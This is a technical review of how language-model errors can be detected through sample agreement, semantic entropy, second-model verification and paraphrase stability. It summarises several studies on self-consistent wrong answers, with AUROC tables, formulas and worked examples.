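In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) study errors that agreement can't detect. They define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer whose meaning the model repeats in every sample, and call all other wrong answers inconsistent errors. They first compared the model's answer at temperature 0 with a reference answer. If it was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, as judged by two-way entailment.

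Among nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger.

Tan and colleagues then measured how well semantic entropy separates each kind of error from right answers:

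| Model | SciQ, self-consistent | SciQ, inconsistent | TriviaQA, self-consistent | TriviaQA, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The low AUROCs follow almost by definition. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, the discrete entropy is zero, and no right answer can score lower. Any right answer whose samples vary in meaning gets a higher risk score than the error, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5. Versions of entropy that use token probabilities can still give values slightly above 0.5.

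More surprisingly, methods with access to the model's internals also did worse on self-consistent errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.82 on inconsistent errors and 0.63 on self-consistent ones. The AUROC of a classifier trained on the model's hidden states fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

The number of self-consistent errors depends on the sampling settings. A model choosing between two one-token answers might pick the wrong one 80% of the time at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that share to 94%, and raises the chance that 15 samples are all wrong from about 4% to about 40%. For some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted, the samples would probably have varied at a higher temperature.

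*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) gives a sense of how common the problem is in practical work. Wang tested three small open models on FinQA, a dataset of questions that financial analysts wrote about excerpts from company filings. To answer, a model must find the right figures and calculate, for example, a percentage change. Each model answered about 6,100 questions. Wang then drew eight more answers to every question that the model got wrong and to 1,500 randomly chosen questions that it got right, and called the original answer confident if all eight matched it. Wang weighted the results so that the shares in the table represent all the questions.

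| Model | All agree, right | All agree, wrong | Some disagree, right | Some disagree, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 19% | 6% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 5% | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 14% | 10% | 18% |

Between 15% and 23% of the unanimous answers were wrong, depending on the model. Wang estimates that 4–6% of the grades are mistaken, which is too few to explain this. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of the three models, yet about 62% of its errors were unanimous, compared with about 13% for Llama-3.1-8B. A rule that flags an answer whenever any sample disagrees would catch most of Llama's errors but fewer than four in ten of Qwen's. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong in some datasets.

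### Agreement on very hard questions

Agreement is a weaker signal on questions near the limit of a model's ability. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1. The participants sampled 50 answers at a time to questions from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

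The rank correlation between the vote share and whether the most common answer was right ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1, the largest model, had a vote share of at least 0.8 in 77% of its GPQA results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. On the same questions, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement 62% of the time, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Accepting answers based on agreement would therefore have meant accepting more from GPT-4.1, although its overall accuracy was slightly lower.

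The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with known versions and a fixed prompt. GPT-4.1 again showed more agreement than mini, though the two models were equally accurate.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content on only 35% of the 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Repeated samples can't reveal this position bias if every prompt lists the options in the same order.

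Self-consistency, which selects the most common sampled answer, also fails when that answer is wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew at least 64 answers to each GPQA question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A majority vote over 64 samples had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama.

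Both results are possible because voting amplifies whatever answer is most common. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 50%, a vote over 64 samples is very rarely right. When the right answer is the most common, voting raises accuracy towards 100%. For a weak model, voting therefore lowers accuracy a little on many questions and raises it a lot on a few. Bahuguna's percentages mostly reflect how hard GPQA is for models of this size, and voting is still the better choice for the total score.

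Bahuguna also used agreement to decide when a full vote was necessary. The procedure accepted the leading answer if at least 75% of eight samples agreed, and otherwise took a vote over 64 samples. It cut the average number of samples to 40 for Qwen and 46 for Llama, while accuracy was practically the same as with a full vote on every question. Even among the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, and Bahuguna does not determine the cause.

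Lucky guesses are part of the explanation. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, considers a model that either knows the answer or guesses at random. If its accuracy is $a$ and a random guess is right with probability $c$, the share of questions it knows is

$$K = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 38.6% on GPQA, where a random guess is right with probability $c = 0.25$. If the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew only 18% of the answers, and 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. No score computed from the model's own output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so the highest possible AUROC was about 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, which looks less poor against that limit.

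The same formula gives about 3% for Bahuguna's Llama model, whose single-sample accuracy was 27.3%. By that estimate, almost nine in ten of its right answers would be guesses, so its results are weak evidence about agreement on questions a model has a fair chance of answering.

### What reasoning does to wrong answers

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. To find out how this affects their errors, Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each with reasoning on and off. This is a cleaner test than comparing different models, because the training and size stay the same. The full study also includes four other models. It contains 74,944 samples, eight for each of 1,171 problems in each of eight set-ups, and half of them come from the two Qwen3 models.

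Althoubi measures how concentrated the errors are with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from a model's samples are the same:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers to a problem and $n_a$ is the number that give the wrong answer $a$. If a model gives five wrong answers, four of them identical, the index is $(4 \times 3 + 1 \times 0)/(5 \times 4) = 0.6$. It would be 1 if all five matched and 0 if they all differed.

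The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

| Problems | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

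If reasoning had no effect, all ten comparisons would show a rise by chance about once in 1,000 times. That probability is calculated as if the comparisons were independent, although they involve only two models from one family.

The index covers only problems where the model gave at least two wrong answers, and there are fewer of these when the model reasons. The index might rise only because the remaining problems are the ones with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where the model gave at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

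Majority voting recovered at least as large a share of the missing accuracy for reasoning models as for the others, even though more concentrated errors should make it less useful. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight recovered a quarter of the missing accuracy in both groups. The reasoning models gained only 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the others, because they had fewer errors to correct. On the other four datasets, the reasoning models recovered 16% of the missing accuracy, compared with 9% for the others.

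The errors that remain with reasoning are harder to outvote, but reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which a wrong answer could win, so voting did not lose overall. The share of problems on which fewer than half of Qwen3's samples were right fell from an average of 37% without reasoning to 14% with it.

Agreement was slightly less effective at detecting errors with reasoning on. On MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.92 for the 8B model and from 0.96 to 0.94 for the 32B model. On the other datasets combined, it fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8B model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B model. These are still good scores, and the direction of the change varied between individual datasets.

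Althoubi also suggests that concentrated errors explain Bahuguna's results, which had lacked an explanation. This fits only loosely, because Bahuguna's two models wrote out some reasoning when prompted but had no special training for it, and nobody has compared their errors with and without that reasoning.

A possible remedy is to give more weight to samples in which the model seems more confident. Althoubi tried seven such methods across eight set-ups and five datasets, using token probabilities, hidden states, response length, words such as "maybe" and other signals. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time.

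Weighting the votes can't correct a self-consistent error, because if all eight votes go to the same wrong answer, that answer wins whatever the weights are. Token probabilities are also a poor guide to which of several reasoned answers is right, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it. Bahuguna looked at samples from Qwen2.5-7B that disagreed with the model's most common answer. In the median case, the model still gave the letter it chose a probability hundreds of millions of times higher than that of the next one.

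### How much a fixed preference explains

The simplest explanation for agreement on a wrong answer is that it is the model's most likely answer. If the model gives it with probability 0.7, about 35 of 50 independent samples will contain it. The samples might also agree more than this, for example because some feature of the prompt pushes a whole batch toward the same answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the agreement fixed answer probabilities can explain.

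They used data with several batches of samples per question. For each batch in which a wrong answer won, they took the other batches for the same question and counted how often the model had given the right answer and each of the wrong ones. They then simulated new batches of independent draws with those probabilities and kept the ones in which a wrong answer won. Their measure is

$$\phi = \frac{\bar{v}_{\text{simulated}}}{\bar{v}_{\text{real}}}$$

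where $\bar{v}$ is the average vote share of the winning wrong answer. A value of 1 means that a fixed preference reproduces all of the agreement.

| Models | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family (three sizes) | 0.81–0.93 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families | 1.00–1.01 | 1.01–1.06 |

Estimating the preferences from only three other batches produces the values slightly above 1, as Zhang and colleagues confirmed with simulated data. A fixed preference therefore accounts for essentially all of the agreement in the open models, but it leaves some unexplained in GPT-4.1, especially on AIME.

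The gap may come entirely from how GPT-4.1's samples were collected. Ding obtained them from students, who wrote their own prompts and whose temperature settings are missing from the data. Zhang and colleagues collected the open models' samples themselves, with one prompt and one temperature. If one student's prompt led to the answer 17 almost every time and another's to 42, each batch would show strong agreement that one could not predict from the other batch. When Zhang and colleagues let the preference vary between batches, the simulated agreement on AIME was more than enough to close the gap. Only a new test of GPT-4.1 with a fixed prompt could separate the model's effect from the procedure's.

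If samples agree just because the model has a fixed tendency to give one answer, more samples from the same prompt only measure that tendency more precisely. Fifty matching answers are stronger evidence of the tendency than five, but they are no stronger evidence that the answer is correct.

### Right answers that disagree

Disagreement can also lead a detector to flag right answers. In Wang's test, 17% of Qwen3-8B's answers differed from at least one of the eight new samples, and about a third of those answers were right. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 65%, and nearly half of those answers were right. Every FinQA question has one correct number, so these false alarms come from occasional errors in the extra samples. A threshold that allows one or two disagreeing samples would avoid some false alarms but miss more wrong answers.

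Other questions have several right answers. A model asked ten times to name a moon of Jupiter might say Io five times, Europa three times and Ganymede twice. Every answer is right, but the vote share is 0.5 and the semantic entropy is 1.03 nats, higher than the 0.90 for the theatre. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested several uncertainty scores for this effect. Right answers scored as more uncertain when a question had several valid answers than when it had only one, so their scores overlapped more with those of wrong answers.

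The answers may also differ only in precision, like the BSkyB dates in Farquhar and colleagues' study. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". The first answer entails the second but not vice versa, so a two-way entailment test puts them in different groups. If ten samples split evenly between them, the entropy is 0.69 nats even though no two answers conflict. The paper proposes recording which answers entail or contradict one another, not only whether they are equivalent.

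Ambiguous questions can cause either kind of mistake. "Who won the World Cup in 2019?" has at least three good answers: the United States in women's football, South Africa in men's rugby and England in men's cricket. If the samples spread over all three, a detector will flag an answer that may be right. But a model may also name the United States every time, so that the samples agree perfectly on an answer that is wrong for someone asking about rugby. *Why Don't You Know?* found that this second pattern matters in practice, because uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the model got wrong. For some models, asking directly how confident they were revealed the ambiguity better.

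Researchers call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from the model's lack of knowledge and aleatoric when it comes from the question itself. An agreement score mixes the two. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that uncertainty predicts errors better when the predictor also receives a signal of how ambiguous the question is. The method needs training questions labeled for ambiguity, which many fields don't have, and the tests covered only English. A user can often get some of the same benefit by asking a narrower question, such as which of Jupiter's moons is the largest.

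### Checking with a second model

A second model may not consistently give the same wrong answer as the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore show some disagreement on most of these questions, even though Qwen's own samples show none.

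Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Verify when Uncertain*, do this with text alone. They sample several answers from the model being tested and several from a second model, the verifier. An entailment classifier compares the first model's answers with one another and with the verifier's. If the first model dates the theatre to 1913 all ten times, while the verifier gives 1911 seven times and 1913 three times, agreement within the first model is 1 but agreement between the two models is 0.3.

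To estimate how much the extra comparisons could help, Xue and colleagues trained a detector on both sets of scores. On TriviaQA, the verifier could improve detection for Llama 3 70B even when it was the weaker model. This makes sense because a weaker verifier can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. But the application has to consult the verifier even when the first model's answers are unanimous, since that is when self-consistent errors occur.

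Tan and colleagues' method needs access to hidden states. They pass a model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and train a classifier to predict from the verifier's hidden states whether the answer is wrong. They then combine the classifier's score with one based on the first model's own hidden states. On Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors in SciQ, adding the verifier raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87.

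Anyone who can see only a commercial model's text cannot use the combined method, but they can use the verifier's half, which needs only the first model's answer and an open model to process it. For Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, a classifier on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B alone had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the combined method. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 on errors of this kind. The classifier must be trained on graded answers, and Tan and colleagues trained and tested it on the same kind of question.

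A second model also helps less the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first. In a small test, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both got wrong. The figure was 10 of 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.7. Given how often each model chose each letter, chance would produce a match 27–38% of the time. The excess over chance was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus.

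These figures are compatible with Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, which is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. Ding counts only questions that both models got wrong, and matches are more likely with only three wrong options. Still, the results suggest that agreement between different companies' models is weaker evidence on hard questions than it seems. On six of the 46 questions, all four models were wrong according to the answer key. On one of these, the key gives B and every model chose D, so the key may be wrong.

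## Paraphrase stability: asking the same question in other words

Comparing models can reveal an error that one model repeats in every sample, and so can asking that model the same question in different words. Repeated sampling only shows how a model responds to one exact wording. If a question has a single right answer and the model gives conflicting answers to two wordings of it, at least one answer is wrong, however often the model repeats it.

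To measure paraphrase stability, a program rewords a question in several ways, checks that each version keeps the original meaning, collects an answer to each in a new conversation, and compares the answers.

### Writing and checking the new questions

A language model usually writes the rewordings. *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked ChatGPT for all of them in a single request, so four rewordings required one extra call to write and four to answer. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) used the open model Qwen3-8B to write six versions of each question, with the sampling temperature set to 1.1 for variety, and dropped any version that repeated the original or an earlier one.

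Gao and colleagues also tried simpler changes to the prompt, such as adding line breaks or extra question marks, or replacing the hidden instruction "You are a helpful assistant" with a similar one. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared these changes with paraphrasing on 1,000 questions with GPT-3.5 and found that paraphrasing separated right answers from wrong ones best. Raising the temperature also helped separate them, but it made the answers less accurate, which paraphrasing did not.

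Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, wanted more varied paraphrases than ChatGPT gave them. Their algorithm deletes a keyword or replaces it with a synonym, a broader term or a narrower one, then combines pieces of the resulting sentences over several rounds. This improved detection on three datasets, but the changes can alter a question's meaning, since a question about a dog may have a different answer from one about an animal.

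Some checks cover only the form of the new question. For one of their test sets, Xin and colleagues accepted a rewording if it wasn't empty, differed from the original and ended with a question mark. A question in which "before" had become "after" would pass. A stricter check is to run the two-way entailment test on the two questions, or to ask a language model whether they must have the same answer.

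### Comparing the answers

Suppose the model answers three versions of the question about the theatre with "The theatre opened in 1911", "The theatre opened in 1913" and "It first welcomed audiences in 1911". The first two answers give different years but share four of their six distinct words, a word overlap of 0.67. The first and third give the same year but share only two of nine, or 0.22. A program that matches answers by counting shared words would therefore group the two that disagree.

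Embeddings handle synonyms better. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. It can place "welcomed audiences" near "opened", but it may do the same with two sentences that differ only in the year. An entailment classifier is better suited to this case because its training includes contradictions. The program should put the original question before every answer, because differences in wording between the paraphrased questions might distort the comparison.

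These differences have mattered less in experiments than the example suggests, probably because most test questions have short answers. Gao and colleagues compared ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, with two embedding-based measures. ROUGE-L performed best in all five rounds of tuning for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Song and colleagues compared two embedding models with an entailment classifier and found only a modest gap. Entailment is the safer choice for longer answers, where a similarity measure can miss one wrong date in a paragraph of matching words.

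### What a new wording adds to another sample

Suppose a question has four wordings, and the model gives answer A in 100% of samples for the first two and 20% for the other two. A program that samples only the first wording finds perfect agreement, but across all four wordings the model gives A 60% of the time.

To see where the disagreement comes from, count A as 1 and any other answer as 0. If $p_i$ is the share of A for wording $i$, $\bar p$ is the average share and $m$ is the number of wordings, the variance splits into two parts:

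$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the total variance. On the right are the average variance within a wording and the variance between wordings.

| Wording | Share of A | Variance within the wording | Squared distance from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
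| Average | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The total variance of 0.24 is the sum of 0.08 within wordings and 0.16 between them, so asking repeatedly in the same words misses two thirds of it.

The split also shows that a fixed number of calls is better divided among the four wordings than used on one. If a program draws 12 answers from one randomly chosen wording, its estimate of the 60% has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.41, because the estimate will land near either 100% or 20%. With three answers from each wording, the typical error is 0.08.

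Cox and colleagues use the same split for free text. They represent each answer as a point in a high-dimensional space, based on its similarity to the other answers, and add up the variance along every dimension. They tested this total variance on GPT-3.5 with the first 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. Every row of the table uses 12 answers per question.

| Wordings × answers to each | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, Natural Questions |
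|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.708 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Results varied by about 0.01 between repeated runs, so the differences between neighbouring rows mean little, but the gain over a single wording is clear. Six wordings with one answer each reached 0.849 on TriviaQA, slightly more than 12 answers to one wording. Semantic entropy also improved, from 0.801 with one wording to 0.831 with four.

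### Does the between-wording part show missing knowledge?

Cox and colleagues call the variance between wordings epistemic, which implies a lack of knowledge, and the variance within wordings aleatoric. Gao and colleagues likewise introduce rewording as a way to capture epistemic uncertainty. Cox and colleagues also describe the variance between wordings more narrowly, as the model's sensitivity to the prompt, and the arithmetic supports only this narrower description.

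A model that has never come across a fact might guess A 60% of the time whatever the wording. The total variance of its answers is then 0.24, and none of it lies between wordings. A model that has learned a fact well may still answer wrongly when one phrase in the question is associated with something else, and the between-wording part of the variance is then large.

A comparison of two versions of Llama 2 supports the same conclusion. The chat version is the base model after further training on conversation and human feedback. With two wordings and six answers to each, differences between wordings accounted for 38% of the chat model's variance on TriviaQA and 34% of the base model's. On Natural Questions, the shares were 32% and 26%. Going from one wording to six also helped the chat model more, raising its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.79 to 0.84, while the base model's rose from 0.875 to 0.881.

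Cox and colleagues' explanation is that the extra training made the chat model's answers depend more on the exact words of the question. This is more natural than the explanation that the between-wording part measures missing knowledge, which would require the chat model to know less than the model it came from. That is possible, since further training can damage what a model has learned.

They also conclude that the base model generalises well from wording to meaning, which is too generous. With only a few samples per wording, some apparent differences always arise by chance. Cox and colleagues put this chance share at one divided by the number of samples per wording, or about 17% here. The base model's 34% is twice that, so its answers also depended on wording.

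### From agreement to a confidence score

One of the earliest methods to compare answers across equivalent questions was SAC3 (2023), which can also consult a second model. SPUQ followed a year later with a simple formula for the confidence in the answer that the user sees:

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

Here $y_0$ is the answer to the original question, $y_i$ is the answer to rewording $i$, and $s$ is their similarity. The weight $w_i$ is the similarity between the original question and the rewording, so a poor paraphrase counts for less. The drawback is that the mildest rewordings, which are the least likely to change the answer, count most.

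Gao and colleagues illustrate the method by asking whether the rapper Jay-Z will turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar, who is over 17 years younger. GPT-3 answered "No" with a probability of 92%, so repeated samples would nearly always agree on the wrong answer. Two of four paraphrases produced "Yes" and two produced "No", so weighting them equally lowers the confidence to 50%.

SPUQ was tested on five GPT and PaLM models and four question-answering datasets. The main measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the observed share of right answers. SPUQ cut this error by about half on average compared with the other methods. On ChatGPT's summaries of news articles, the error was 0.21 with SPUQ and 0.41 with repeated sampling of the same prompt. The benefit levelled off at about five rewordings.

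Rewording doesn't account for all of this, because SPUQ can also change the temperature. In the five rounds of tuning for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, the best settings always included a higher temperature, and in one round they used extra tokens instead of paraphrases. Also, when a model is overconfident, anything that lowers all its confidence scores will reduce calibration error, even if the ranking of the answers stays the same. But the correlation between confidence and accuracy improved similarly, so SPUQ did more than lower the scores.

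### Working back from the answers to the questions

Song and colleagues turn the comparison around and measure how many different questions could have led to a given answer. They start with ten versions of a question, the original and nine paraphrases, and build two tables of similarities, one for the questions and one for the answers. Dividing each row by its sum turns the similarities into probabilities, $P_x$ for questions and $P_y$ for answers. The score, called Inv-Entropy, is

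$$H = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i, \qquad q_i = \sum_k P_y[i,k]\,P_x[k,i]$$

The quantity $q_i$ is the probability of returning to the starting point in two steps. The first step goes from answer $i$ to a similar answer $k$, and the second goes from question $k$ to a similar question. The program collects several answers to each question and averages the score over random selections of these answers.

Disagreement among the answers raises the score, but only if the questions differ measurably from one another. If every pair of the ten questions has a similarity of 0.8, the score is 2.30 when all the answers match and 2.57 when no answer resembles any other. If the similarity between questions is 0.5, the score for completely dissimilar answers rises to 3.10. But if the paraphrases are perfect and every pair has a similarity of 1, the score is 2.30 whatever the answers are. The need for measurable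 differences may be why Song and colleagues' more drastic rewordings worked better than ChatGPT's.

The next table gives their AUROCs for GPT-3.5 with ChatGPT's paraphrases. For each dataset, the middle column shows the best method from outside their framework.

| Dataset | Inv-Entropy | Best rival | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| SciQ | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
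| Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Inv-Entropy came first on all five datasets, but the margins of error are around 0.05, so only its lead on MMLU is convincing. There are also reasons to doubt the figures for the rival methods. Cox and colleagues, who also used GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, measured an AUROC of 0.76 for semantic entropy with six samples of one wording and 0.80 with 12, far above the 0.58 in this comparison. Kernel language entropy scored between 0.33 and 0.36 on every dataset, which suggests a fault in the set-up, because a score so consistently worse than guessing would be useful if reversed.

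### Different questions that need the same fact

A rewording is still a direct question about the same fact. *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (Feng, Htut and colleagues, 2024) adds indirect questions that can't be answered without knowing that fact. For the theatre, such a question might be "How old was the theatre in 1950?"

The DiverseAgentEntropy method gives each of five copies of the same model, called agents, a different question. Every agent answers its own question and the original one. In each later round, an agent receives the question and answer of another agent that disagrees with it, then either keeps or revises its own answer. The exchange ends when all agents agree, when no agent has changed its answer for two rounds, or after a set number of rounds.

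The final score is the entropy of the agents' answers, with less weight for agents that changed their answers more often. An agent that changed its answer $r_j$ times in $R$ rounds has a weight proportional to $R - r_j + 1$. Suppose that over four rounds three agents answered 1911 every time, while two ended on 1913 after three changes each. Each of the first three has a weight of 5, and each of the other two has a weight of 2. The weighted share for 1911 is 15/19, or 79%, and the entropy is 0.51 nats. With equal weights, it would be 0.67 nats.

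Feng and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Across all questions, its AUROC was 0.83 for Claude, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy from five samples of the original question. For Llama, the AUROCs were 0.71 and 0.69. The largest gain was on FreshQA, which includes questions about recent events, where Claude's AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.84.

Their comparison of abstention rules shows which parts of the method help:

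| What the model does | Claude, answer rate | Claude, accuracy of answers | Llama, answer rate | Llama, accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the original question five times | 87% | 82% | 97% | 79% |
| Answers five equivalent questions | 85% | 82% | 92% | 82% |
| Answers five more varied questions | 66% | 86% | 88% | 81% |
| Answers five varied questions, then compares them in rounds | 78% | 88% | 92% | 84% |

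Plain rewording did no better than resampling for Claude. For Llama, it was somewhat more accurate but had a lower answer rate. The more varied questions made Claude abstain on a third of the dataset. Only the version with several rounds improved accuracy without losing so many answers.

That version also uses many more calls than the five-sample methods, and it no longer measures paraphrase stability alone, because each agent sees answers that contradict its own. The exchange seems to improve answers more often than it makes them worse. For Claude, it fully corrected 18% of the wrong cases and made 2.5% of the right ones partly wrong. For Llama, the figures were 27% and 9%.

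### Changing the start of the answer

A user can also keep the question the same and choose how the model's answer begins. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) made an older GPT-3 model begin its answer with a phrase such as "I am not sure but it could be", then checked whether the rest matched the answer it had given without the phrase. This method needs only one extra response.

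The model kept 87.5% of its right answers and 45.2% of its wrong ones on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. The effect came from the disturbance rather than its meaning, so the phrase didn't have to express doubt. With "It must be", the model kept 83% of the right answers and 33% of the wrong ones.

Only 34.5% of the original answers were right. At these rates, about 302 right answers and 296 wrong ones out of 1,000 would stay the same after the uncertain phrase, so an unchanged answer was right only about half the time. About 43 right answers and 359 wrong ones would change, so a changed answer was wrong 89% of the time. For this model and these hard questions, a change was much stronger evidence of a wrong answer than stability was of a right one.

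Joo and colleagues used an entailment classifier to turn the comparison into a score and tested it on larger sets, with good results for a method that needs one extra call. On HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.73 with the uncertain phrase and 0.75 with "It must be", about the same as the 0.73 of SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant with eight samples. On Natural Questions, it reached 0.74 with the uncertain phrase, compared with 0.68 for SelfCheckGPT.

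### Misconceptions that survive every wording

Rewording a question can expose some self-consistent errors, such as GPT-3's answer about Jay-Z, but only those that depend on the prompt's wording. If a model has learned from its training data the misconception that Napoleon was unusually short, it will probably give that answer however the user phrases the question, and the error will get a perfect stability score.

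TruthfulQA is the natural test, because its questions target false beliefs that are common in human writing. It was the hardest of Feng and colleagues' five datasets. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.57 for Claude and 0.55 for Llama, barely better than chance. DiverseAgentEntropy, which uses varied questions and several rounds of comparison, raised these only to 0.62 and 0.59.

Agents can also agree on a wrong answer when a question is beyond the model's knowledge. Feng and colleagues ran their procedure on 50 questions that the model definitely could not answer. The agents settled on "I don't know" in 54% of cases and never agreed in 36%. In the other 10%, they agreed on a wrong answer, but that is only five questions, so the true rate could be quite different.

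Kim and colleagues provide a more recent but indirect measure, classing 36% of wrong answers as confident errors that no variant of the prompt corrected. In some of those cases, the model may have given different wrong answers to different variants, which would lower its stability score. The 36% is therefore an upper limit on the share of errors in that test that a stability score would miss completely.

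### Paraphrases that ask something else

A stability score also fails if the new question isn't equivalent to the old one. The model may then answer both correctly, and the program will count the difference as a sign of error. The risk grows with the number of paraphrases. If each has a 10% chance of changing the question, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of four does so is

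$$1 - 0.9^4 = 0.34$$

Even careful work can include a paraphrase that changes the question. In Gao and colleagues' Jay-Z example, one paraphrase begins "Is it possible that" instead of "Will", so it asks only whether something could happen. The correct answer is "yes" to both versions, so the change does no harm there. It would do harm with a question such as "Will it rain in Madrid tomorrow?", where the two versions could have different correct answers.

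Feng and colleagues had another model, Llama 3.1 70B, review 500 generated questions from each of the two models they tested. About 95% still required the fact that the original question asked for. At a 5% failure rate, about one in five sets of four new questions would contain at least one that did not require that fact. This standard was also looser than requiring the questions to mean the same thing, and the reviewing model could make mistakes.

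Xin and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar their paraphrases were to the original text. Qwen3-8B's paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.81 on CosmosQA, a reading test, and 0.84 on a set of medical questions, but only 0.54 on HellaSwag, where the model must choose how a scene continues. Xin and colleagues attribute the low value to HellaSwag's longer and more varied texts. That may be right, but we can't tell from average similarity whether the right answer has stayed the same, because a paraphrase can drop the word "not" and still score highly.

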